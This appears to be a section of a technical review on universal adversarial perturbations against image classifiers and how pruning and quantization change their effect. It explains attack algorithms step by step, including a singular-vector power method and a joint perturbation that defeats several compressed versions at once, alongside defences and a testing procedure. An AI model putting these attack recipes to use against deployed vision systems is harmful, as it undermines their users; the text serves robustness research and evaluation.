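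Soft filter pruning (SFP) removes the filters with the smallest norms, which by this account contribute little to the attack. That would explain why SFP gave no clear protection against untargeted white-box UAPs. But Borkar and colleagues kept all the filters and did not compute a new UAP afterwards. Their ranking of filters may also work less well for ResNet-18, because batch normalization rescales each filter's output, so a filter with small weights can still produce a large output.

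### Directions that many images share

A UAP might also work by following directions in pixel space that a layer amplifies for many images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this idea into an attack. They start from the Jacobian Jᵢ(x), the table of derivatives of layer i's outputs with respect to the pixel values of image x. For a small perturbation v,

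fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x) v

where fᵢ(x) is the list of the layer's outputs. They then look for the v that changes these outputs most over a batch of images:

maximize Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ) v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = ε

This is the same as stacking the images' Jacobians into one tall matrix and finding its (p, q)-singular vector, the direction that the matrix amplifies most when the input is measured in the p-norm and the output in the q-norm. The researchers used the max norm for the input and mostly q = 10 for the output, which emphasizes the largest changes.

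Suppose a layer multiplies a change to the first pixel by 2 for both images A and B, and a change to the second pixel by 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. An attack on A alone would change the second pixel. A universal attack with q = 2 would change the first, because its combined score is 2² + 2² = 8, compared with 2.5² + 0.5² = 6.5 for the second.

The stacked matrix for 64 images and one layer of VGG-19 would fill about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoid storing it with a power method, which needs only products with the matrix:

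1. Choose a batch of images, a layer and a starting pattern v.
2. Multiply v by every image's Jacobian to see how the layer's outputs change.
3. Raise the magnitude of each change to the power q − 1, keep its sign, and carry the result back to the pixels with the transposed Jacobians.
4. Keep only the sign of each pixel's value, so that every pixel changes by the full budget, and repeat from step 2.

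At a budget of 10, patterns computed from 64 images had fooling rates of up to 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. The iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed about 3,000 images to reach a rate near 60%. Since 64 images cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, the directions that the networks amplify must be largely the same for images of different classes.

However, the strength of the amplification predicts the fooling rate poorly. In VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 6,283 gave a fooling rate of 50%, and one with 1,166 gave 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rates across whole networks, and say that VGG-19's singular values are generally larger than VGG-16's. But in all four layers where they list values for both, VGG-16's are 1.5 to 2.1 times as large, although VGG-19 was easier to fool. A compressed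 network with a smaller top singular value is therefore not necessarily harder to fool.

Layers near the input gave the best patterns. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, found the same on newer networks, including vision transformers. With 256 images, the original singular-vector attack fooled their nine networks on 13% to 50% of images, and the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues fooled them on 8% to 19%. They attribute the gradient method's low rates to the small training set, since that method needs more images.

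If early layers matter most, the compression in the UAP study left much of the vulnerability in place, because post-training pruning skipped the first block and the quantized networks kept 8 bits in the first layer. SFP pruned every layer, and UAPs transferred less well to and from the SFP networks. This is an inference, and Khrulkov and Oseledets's account of transfer counts against it. They suggest that their patterns transfer because all networks learn to detect edges. Their VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. If so, the SFP networks should also have been vulnerable to UAPs from the full network.

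For one vision transformer, Kuvshinova and colleagues found a pattern that follows the grid the network uses to cut images into squares. Pruning or rounding the weights doesn't change that grid, so a UAP that exploits it may still work after either.

### What compression does to the strongest direction

A single linear layer with weight table W shows what deleting units can do. W stretches an input direction v of length 1 by ‖Wv‖, and its top singular value, σ₁, is the largest such stretch. Each row w of W belongs to one unit. Deleting that row gives

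‖W′v‖² = ‖Wv‖² − (w · v)²

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has rows (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2). The layer stretches a change to the first pixel by √(16 + 9) = 5 and a change to the second by 2. Deleting the smallest row doesn't affect the largest stretch, σ₁, but it removes all response to the second pixel, which an attack on a particular image might have used. Deleting (3, 0) instead lowers σ₁ to 4. In general, deleting a row of length s lowers σ₁² by at most s², so removing small filters can barely reduce the largest stretch.

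The units' activity enters the same calculation. If unit k is active on a share aₖ of images, the average squared response of a ReLU layer to v is

Σₖ aₖ (wₖ · v)²

With activity rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05 and a response of 1 from each unit, this gives 1.75, the same average as in the earlier example. So a universal direction depends on both large weights and frequent activity.

With more layers, pruning can have the opposite effect. Barsbey and colleagues write the Jacobian of a fully connected network as

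J(x) = D_λ W_λ … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where λ is the number of layers and each D is a table that keeps the units active on x and sets the others to zero. Units in such a product can cancel each other. Suppose one pixel feeds two active units with weights of 3 and 2, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. Raising the pixel by 1 changes the result by 3 − 2 = 1. If pruning removes the second unit, the same change has an effect of 3. Pruning could therefore make a UAP stronger even if no other weight changes.

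Rounding the weights adds an error matrix ΔW to the weight matrix W. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) measures this error by its largest singular value, ‖ΔW‖₂, and calls the loss from quantization large when this value exceeds 1. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) uses the same measure and points out that it depends only on the weights, not on any input. This makes it a natural quantity to examine for universal attacks.

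If the rounding error ΔW is small relative to σ₁, the direction that the original layer stretches most is still stretched nearly as much as any other after rounding. The rounded layer stretches that direction by at least σ₁ − ‖ΔW‖₂ and no direction by more than σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖₂. Suppose a layer has 128 filters of 576 weights each, with all weights between −1 and 1, and σ₁ is 12. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, ‖ΔW‖₂ is about 0.08 when weights are rounded to evenly spaced 8-bit values and 6.8 with 2-bit values. The original direction therefore keeps at least about 99% of the maximum stretch at 8 bits, but is only guaranteed to keep 28% at 2 bits.

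This estimate fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred almost intact above 8 bits. It doesn't explain why a LAVAN patch lost about a third of its success on Swin-S when Guesmi and colleagues rounded the finished network to 8 bits. It also leaves out the rounding of activations, and quantization-aware training can move the weights much further than rounding does.

### When a few directions dominate

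Making a network easier to compress can strengthen its top directions. Barsbey and colleagues compare layers with the same Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. A layer with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and one with 10, 0, 0 and 0 both have a Frobenius norm of 10. The second is far easier to compress because it has only one nonzero singular value, but it stretches the corresponding direction twice as much as the first layer stretches any direction.

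Their bound for a layer with h singular values, of which k are dominant, is

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − δ) / (1 − β)) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here δ is the weaker singular values' share of the total of all singular values, and β is the relative drop from the largest dominant value to the smallest dominant value. The limit rises when there are fewer dominant values or a larger drop among them. It is exactly 5 for the even layer but 20 for the concentrated one, which is twice the true value, so it shows how the stretch tends to change but doesn't predict it accurately.

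To test the mechanism, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They held the hidden layer's Frobenius norm fixed and added a penalty that concentrates its singular values. As the penalty grew, accuracy under input-specific attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the top singular directions and moved the hidden activations further relative to those of the clean image. These measurements directly support the proposed cause, whereas most evidence on compression and UAPs consists only of success rates.

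The same account fits the team's finding, repeated on ResNet-18, that UAPs are more effective when weights are concentrated, but not when they are larger. Conversely, networks trained to resist universal perturbations had a smaller β than networks trained to resist input-specific ones.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary pruning. Pruning a finished network removes weak parts and keeps the dominant ones, so it should preserve a vulnerability that training has already created. SFP repeatedly zeroes small filters during training, which might concentrate the weights in the other filters and make the network more vulnerable to its own UAPs. This is an inference, and Matachana and colleagues found no such effect in their white-box tests. If SFP removed only 10% of the filters, the effect could be too small to see. Comparing the filter norms and singular values of the full and SFP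 networks would show whether the weights became more concentrated.

### Different features

If SFP networks learn different features, as Matachana and colleagues suggest, they should have different weaknesses, but not necessarily fewer. This would explain why SFP networks resisted UAPs from other networks but not their own, the two main results for untargeted attacks. However, the researchers inferred the difference in features from the transfer results and did not measure it.

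Comparing features unit by unit would not work, because two networks can represent the same feature with different units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem. To apply it, researchers would show both networks the same images and record one layer's activations in tables A and B, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, they would compute

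CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

using Frobenius norms. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. For instance, a unit with centred activations of 1, 0 and −1 on three images has a CKA of 1 with a unit that gives 2, 0 and −2, and a CKA of 0 with one that gives 1, −2 and 1.

The comparison needs several full networks trained from different random starts. If two full networks have a CKA of 0.9 in some layer, but a full network and an SFP network have a CKA of 0.6, SFP changes the features more than separate training does. If both values are near 0.6, separate training is enough to explain the difference. Networks pruned after training should have a CKA close to 1 with the originals.

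Two networks with similar activations on clean images may still respond differently to a UAP, so researchers could add a second measurement. They could compute the top singular direction of the stacked Jacobians for each of two networks and take the cosine between the two directions. Both directions are lists of pixel values, so they are comparable even when the hidden units are not. If the changed-features explanation is right, pairs of networks with a low cosine should also show weak transfer. Nobody appears to have published either measurement for the networks in the UAP study.

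### Growth from layer to layer

For quantized networks, the effect of rounding may depend on how much the perturbation has grown before it reaches a layer. *Defensive Quantization* measures this growth by the distance between a layer's activations on the clean image, A, and on the perturbed image, A′, relative to the size of the clean activations:

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Lin, Gan and Han computed D after the first layer of a Wide ResNet for 128 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets from 1 to 8. Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced D at small budgets but increased it at budgets above about 3. In VGG-16, D also grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits.

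Suppose activations run from 0 to 1, so that 2-bit rounding has steps of 1/3. A change of 10/255, or 0.039, is far smaller than a step. If each layer multiplies the change by 1.5, it reaches 0.298 after five layers and 0.447 after six, which is more than a full step, so rounding can no longer remove it.

This example ignores the rounding in earlier layers, which might erase the change before it grows, although rounding does not reliably erase even small changes. If activations were spread evenly between levels, a shift of 0.039 would push about 12% of them over a threshold, and each of those would jump by 1/3. The average change would still be 0.039, but the average squared change would be 8.5 times as large as without rounding. Rounding shrinks small perturbations only if most activations lie well away from a threshold, as the many zeros after a ReLU do.

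To limit the growth, *Defensive Quantization* adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty is zero when every singular value is 1. A layer can multiply a perturbation's Euclidean length by at most its largest singular value, so six layers whose largest value is 1.5 can multiply it by up to 11.4, while six whose largest value is 1 cannot increase it.

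The table gives the accuracy of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty (β = 0.001). The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a budget of 8.

| Activation bits | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
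| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, quantization made the networks much less robust, even at 5 bits, where clean accuracy barely changed. With the penalty, every quantized network did slightly better than the full-precision one, as expected if rounding absorbs perturbations that stay small. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points, while rounding added 0.7 to 2.7 points.

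PGD, a stronger attack, removed nearly all of the benefit at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary full-precision network kept 1% accuracy under PGD, and a 1-bit network with a stronger penalty kept 4%. When the perturbations came from a separate VGG-16, the 1-bit network did worse, with 50% accuracy against 64% for the full-precision one. On SVHN, the 1-bit network did slightly better than the full-precision one under both attacks.

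The parallel Matachana and colleagues draw with their own results is weak because only the quantized networks in this comparison, not the full-precision ones, had the penalty.

If the growth account is right, plain quantization should make a network more vulnerable at a budget of 10. In Shrestha and Großmann's CIFAR-10 results, networks quantized to 1 to 4 bits are slightly more vulnerable to UAPs, but the differences are too small to be clear evidence. UAPs may also grow less than the input-specific perturbations in *Defensive Quantization*, because a single pattern cannot match the directions the network amplifies most for every image. If so, rounding would absorb UAPs up to a larger budget. Plotting D by layer for a UAP and a PGD perturbation of the same size would test whether UAPs grow less.

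The penalty might work better against UAPs than against other attacks, because it pushes both small and large singular values toward 1. A singular value of 1.5 adds (1.5² − 1)², or 1.56, to the sum, and one of 0.5 adds 0.56. This counteracts the concentration that Barsbey and colleagues link to universal attacks. Nobody seems to have tested the penalty against UAPs.

### Dominant features

Another possible explanation is that the network recognizes a UAP as a feature. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together. They correlated the logits (raw class scores) from each separate input with those from the combined input to see which influenced the combined result more.

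They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combination the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph had the higher correlation.

When a UAP targeting the class "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits for the combined input correlated strongly with those for the UAP alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone, so the image acted much like background noise. An untargeted UAP also dominated the image, but less strongly. The logits for input-specific perturbations alone correlated only weakly with those for the combined input, so these perturbations seem to form a feature only together with the image they were made for. The main analysis uses one image and one target class, with further examples in a supplement.

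Zhang and colleagues' account suggests that compression should weaken transferred UAPs less than transferred input-specific perturbations, although they did not test compressed networks. A pattern that the network responds to even without an image should survive small changes to the network better than one that depends on a precise interaction with a single image. Shrestha and Großmann found better transfer for UAPs, but they gave UAPs at least twice the perturbation budget. A fairer test would use equal budgets and feed the UAP alone to the compressed network, to see whether the resulting logits still match those for perturbed images.

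In a related argument summarized in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Jetley and colleagues claim that the directions in image space that give a network its accuracy are the same ones that make it vulnerable. If so, compression that preserves accuracy should preserve vulnerability. The white-box results for pruned networks fit this prediction. On SVHN, transfer to SFP networks was weak even though they were almost as accurate as the full network. On this account, that would mean different directions can give similar accuracy.

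### Sparse representations

*On the Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks and Sparse Representations*, by Weitzner and Giryes, attributes the vulnerability partly to the images. A sparse representation describes an image as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The paper shows that algorithms that find these combinations are also sensitive to small perturbations, and that common attacks on neural networks can be expressed as attacks on an image's sparse representation. This holds even when the network has no information about the dictionary, which could explain why one perturbation works on many images and many networks.

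Weitzner and Giryes present this as a possible explanation. If it is right, compression should not remove the weakness, because the images stay the same, and UAPs should also transfer between networks with no weights in common. However, UAPs transfer only weakly from the SFP network to the full one on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a shared representation can explain at most part of a UAP's effect.

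*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) proposes making the input sparse before classification to defend against perturbations with a limited max norm. Pruning instead makes the weights sparse and leaves the perturbed image unchanged, so any benefit from that defence may not carry over to pruned networks.

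## Can compression be turned into a defence?

Compression by itself is a weak defence against UAPs, but a compressed network can keep much of the robustness it gained from adversarial training. Matachana and colleagues propose running differently compressed versions of one model on different devices, so that no single UAP defeats them all. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker who obtains several versions can optimize one UAP against all of them.

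### Different versions on different devices

The proposal is meant for companies that have to compress their networks anyway. Since UAPs often lose strength between compression methods, Matachana and colleagues expect an attacker to need a separate UAP for each version. If version k runs on a share sₖ of the devices, the average error rate that a pattern v causes is

UER_all(v) = Σₖ sₖ · UERₖ(v)

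In a hypothetical case, three versions are equally common, and an attacker extracts the first and computes a UAP on it. The UAP has a UER of 80% on the first version, 75% on the second and 40% on the third. The average is 65%, compared with 80% if every device ran the first version. Most of this reduction comes from the third version. If its UER were also 75%, the average would be 77%.

So UAPs need to transfer poorly between the versions, and for most pairs in the UAP study they did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the UAP made on PP2 worked well on all three quantized networks. The SFP networks resisted transferred UAPs better, but replacing the full network with SFP on a third of the devices would raise the average clean error by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.2 points on SVHN. If separate training caused the resistance, a company could get the same benefit by training each version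 from a different random start.

The evidence on mixing bit widths is divided. Shrestha and Großmann found poor transfer between separately trained networks of different precision, which favours the proposal. But *Guarding Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Cloud/Edge Services* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one UAP can defeat quantized models at several precision levels, and its abstract reports that the models were vulnerable. If those models all came from a single trained network, shared weights could explain the disagreement, since UAPs transfer best between versions of the same network.

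The attacker's extra work is mainly in obtaining the versions, because computing a UAP is quick. The gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues took 16 minutes on an ImageNet VGG-16. An attacker with one UAP per version must also find out which version a device runs, or try the UAPs in turn.

### One perturbation for all versions

An attacker who holds all the versions can avoid that problem by maximizing their summed losses:

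maximize Σₖ sₖ Σᵢ Lₖ(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

The gradient method barely changes. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on every version, takes the weighted average and moves v by the sign of that average. The attacker should first rescale the logits of any version with saturated outputs, so that its gradient counts in the average.

The best single UAP against the three invented versions causes at least 65% errors on average, because the attacker could reuse the first UAP, which already achieves that rate. Its average can't exceed the average of the rates that each version's own best UAP achieves, which is about 77% if those rates are 80%, 78% and 74%. The mixture therefore lowers the error rate under attack by about 3 to 15 points compared with running the first version everywhere, depending on how well one UAP can work against all three.

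*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* includes an experiment of this kind with three uncompressed CIFAR-10 networks. The researchers trained one UAP generator on each network and a fourth on a combination of all three losses. The table gives the resulting error rates, with averages added.

| UAP made on | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
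| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | 75.0% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 68.1% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| all three together | 49.9% | 74.2% | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| each network separately | 66.6% | 75.0% | 85.1% | 75.6% |

The joint UAP almost matched the separate ones on DenseNet and ResNet-101, but on VGG-19 it did worse than any single-network UAP. On average it was only 1.5 points better than the UAP from ResNet-101 and 5.9 points worse than using a separate UAP for each network. Mixing these networks would therefore give some protection even against an attacker who has all of them.

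However, running VGG-19 on every device would have been better still. The UAP made against VGG-19 alone caused a 66.6% error rate, lower than the joint UAP caused across the mixture, and VGG-19 still does better after correcting for errors on clean inputs. A company considering a mixture should first check whether its most robust version would do better alone.

Compressed versions of one model are usually more alike than these three architectures, so a joint UAP should fool them more easily. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The closest precedent is the mixed-precision defence of Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, which Tramèr and colleagues defeated with input-specific attacks.

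Keeping one version secret may not help much either. Liu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16 on ImageNet and tested the resulting UAPs on six networks, at least four of which were not used to make them. The average fooling rate was 76% to 77%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports further gains in transfer between uncompressed networks. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (2024) introduces an attack that uses only the layers on the device when a network is split between a device and a server.

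### Training against universal perturbations

A company can instead train the network to resist UAPs before compressing it. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that a network trained on images with a few ready-made UAPs added would be expected to resist only those patterns, and that computing a new UAP from scratch after each weight update would take too long.

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training solves this by updating the network and the pattern together. It treats training as a min-max problem:

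min over w of [ max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ]

Here w stands for the network's weights and N for the number of images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst pattern for the current weights. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find weights for which even that pattern does little harm. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Add the current v to a mini-batch of images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
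2. Compute the average gradient g of the loss with respect to v, and replace v with v + ε · sign(g).
3. Clip v to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

Each step changes an entry of the pattern by ε, the full perturbation budget. With ε = 8, an entry at +8 falls to 0 when its gradient turns negative and to −8 if the next gradient is negative too, so the pattern can adapt quickly as the network changes. Computing the gradients for the pattern and the network's weights separately doubles the training time, but a variant that computes both in one pass adds almost none.

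The table gives the accuracy of uncompressed Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed the UAPs on the trained networks, with a budget of 8.

| Training | Clean images | Under a UAP |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| adversarial, with FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| adversarial, with PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| universal, cheaper variant | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Universal training gave the best protection and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under a UAP from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) also found that ordinary adversarial training was surprisingly effective against UAPs but lowered clean accuracy more than necessary. Its method minimizes a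 close upper bound on the loss that a UAP can cause, and it achieved high robustness with a smaller drop in accuracy.

### Does the protection survive compression?

Shafahi and colleagues did not compress their networks, so the most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Canady and colleagues, who built a cloud service that trains models adversarially, quantizes them after training and distributes them to devices. Their abstract reports that these quantized models were effective against "such UAPs", which most likely means the UAPs that had defeated the undefended models. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models resist a new UAP computed on the defended model.

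Rounding should preserve the protection if the winning class has a large enough lead on perturbed images. Suppose rounding changes every class score by at most r, for any image with any pattern within the budget. The network's answer then cannot change if the winning class leads by more than 2r. If r is 0.4, a lead of 1 is enough, but if coarser rounding raises r to 1.5, the lead must exceed 3. The lead on perturbed images may be much smaller than on clean ones.

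*David and Goliath* gives indirect support for mild quantization. Costa and Pinto tested four defences that alter training and two that clean the input, all against input-specific attacks. The training defences generally moved images farther from the decision boundary, and this held after rounding to 8 or 16 bits. These defences also add no computation on the device. But Costa and Pinto argue that they still need to address adversarial examples transferred from full-precision networks.

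Universal training may be more fragile under compression than PGD training. Shafahi and colleagues' universally trained network kept only 17.2% accuracy when PGD computed a separate perturbation for each image. Most images therefore still had a perturbation that fooled the network, but no single perturbation worked on many of them. Pruning or coarse rounding could change the network so that one perturbation works on many images again. This is an inference, and testing it would require computing a new UAP on the compressed network.

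Ordinary fine-tuning after pruning could also weaken the protection. The obvious remedy is to continue universal training during fine-tuning, much as Wang, Liao and colleagues repeated adversarial training on their pruned VGG-16. Nobody seems to have tested this remedy.

Another option leaves the compressed network unchanged. *Defense Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2018) describes a small network placed in front of the classifier to remove UAPs, and a detector that decides whether to use the cleaned image. They report success rates of up to 96.4% against unseen UAPs, and a cleaning network trained for one classifier also protected another. One such network might therefore serve several compressed versions, but it uses memory and power that compression was meant to save. Shafahi and colleagues also note that, in input-specific attacks, attackers who know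 about input cleaning have easily bypassed it.

### Training and compressing together

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, make compression a constraint on adversarial training. They write each layer's weight table as

W = UV + C

and allow the tables U, V and C at most k nonzero entries in total across all layers. Each table may also contain at most 2ᵇ different nonzero values, where b is the bit width. A product of two sparse tables can represent structure that would need many more entries in W itself, and C corrects what the product misses.

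Satisfying both limits in one step is hard, so the method keeps two copies of the weights. In each round, it perturbs a batch of images with PGD, adjusts the first copy to lower the loss on them and keeps only that copy's k largest entries. It then groups the values of the second copy into 2ᵇ clusters plus zero. A penalty on the difference between the copies pulls them together.

The researchers compared this with doing adversarial training, pruning and adversarial fine-tuning in sequence. The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 in both training and testing.

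| Weights kept | In sequence, 32 bits | Jointly, 32 bits | Jointly, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.69% | 48.75% | 48.10% |
| 0.3% | 42.47% | 46.45% | 44.86% |
| 0.1% | 33.98% | 36.08% | 35.29% |

The joint method scored two to four points higher than the sequence. Rounding to 8 bits then lowered the score by at most 1.6 points and reduced the stored size by another factor of four. Ordinary pruning without a defence kept good clean accuracy but left the networks much less robust.

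Gui and colleagues tested only input-specific attacks, but a network that resists these also resists UAPs with the same budget. The 8-bit network with 0.5% of its weights remaining would therefore keep at least about 48% accuracy under any UAP with a budget of 8, provided PGD came close to the strongest input-specific attack.

Quantization without adversarial training has weaker support as a defence. In *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues used QKeras, a tool for quantization-aware training, to fit a network with about a million parameters into 410 kilobytes. On CIFAR-10, the network was on average 8.3% more accurate under input-specific attacks than a standard benchmark network for small devices. They attribute the improvement partly to Jacobian regularization, a penalty on how strongly a layer's outputs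 respond to its inputs, which they claim QKeras applies automatically.

Their proof does not establish this. It relies on the fact that QKeras passes each layer's Jacobian backwards during training, but ordinary training does that too, without penalizing large values. The two networks also had different architectures, so the gain may not come from quantization. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) repeats the claim about Jacobian regularization.

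The table shows how little of this work used UAPs.

| Work | Compression | Defence | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | none | universal adversarial training | UAPs, with some input-specific tests |
| Zhou, Canady and colleagues | quantization after training | adversarial training | UAPs |
| Gui and colleagues | pruning, factorization and quantization | adversarial training throughout | input-specific |
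| *David and Goliath* | quantization after training | altered training or input cleaning | input-specific |
| Ayaz and colleagues | quantization during training | quantization itself | input-specific |
| Guesmi and colleagues, including TriQDef (2026) | quantization, mostly during training | training on patched images | patches |

### Testing a compressed network before release

A weak attack can make a compressed network look safe, so a company should test the network against UAPs from several sources and judge it by the most damaging one. The following procedure combines the checks that exposed false robustness in earlier studies.

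1. **Test the version that will ship.** Run it on the device or on software that reproduces its arithmetic exactly. Record its clean error and that of the full network on the same images, and include random noise of the same size as the UAPs for comparison.
2. **Compute UAPs on that version with suitable gradients.** Use a straight-through estimator for rounded activations, and try several step sizes and starting patterns. Rescale the logits if the outputs are saturated, as in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. Exact gradients are unavailable for some formats, including the one Costa and Pinto tested, where the number of fractional bits varies within a layer. A UAP computed on a floating-point copy then counts as a transfer attack, so add a search that uses no gradients.
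3. **Bring in UAPs from related networks.** Make them on the full network, on versions with other bit widths or pruning methods, and on all versions together using their summed losses. If the company trained a defence, compute new UAPs after compression as well.
4. **Compare the results.** If an imported UAP does more damage than the version's own, the search in the second step has failed. Use the imported pattern as a new starting point and search again.
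5. **Report errors with and without the attack.** Choose the most damaging UAP on one set of images and measure it on another, at several budgets. Give the clean error, the UER and the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Repeat the test on a second training run to see how much the figures vary.

Suppose a compressed network has a clean error of 8%, and its UER is 58% under its own UAP, 70% under the full network's UAP, and 79% under a joint UAP. After correction for clean errors, the network's own UAP destroys about 54% of its correct answers and the joint UAP about 77%. The company should report the 77% figure and treat the 54% figure as a sign that its white-box attack needs improvement.
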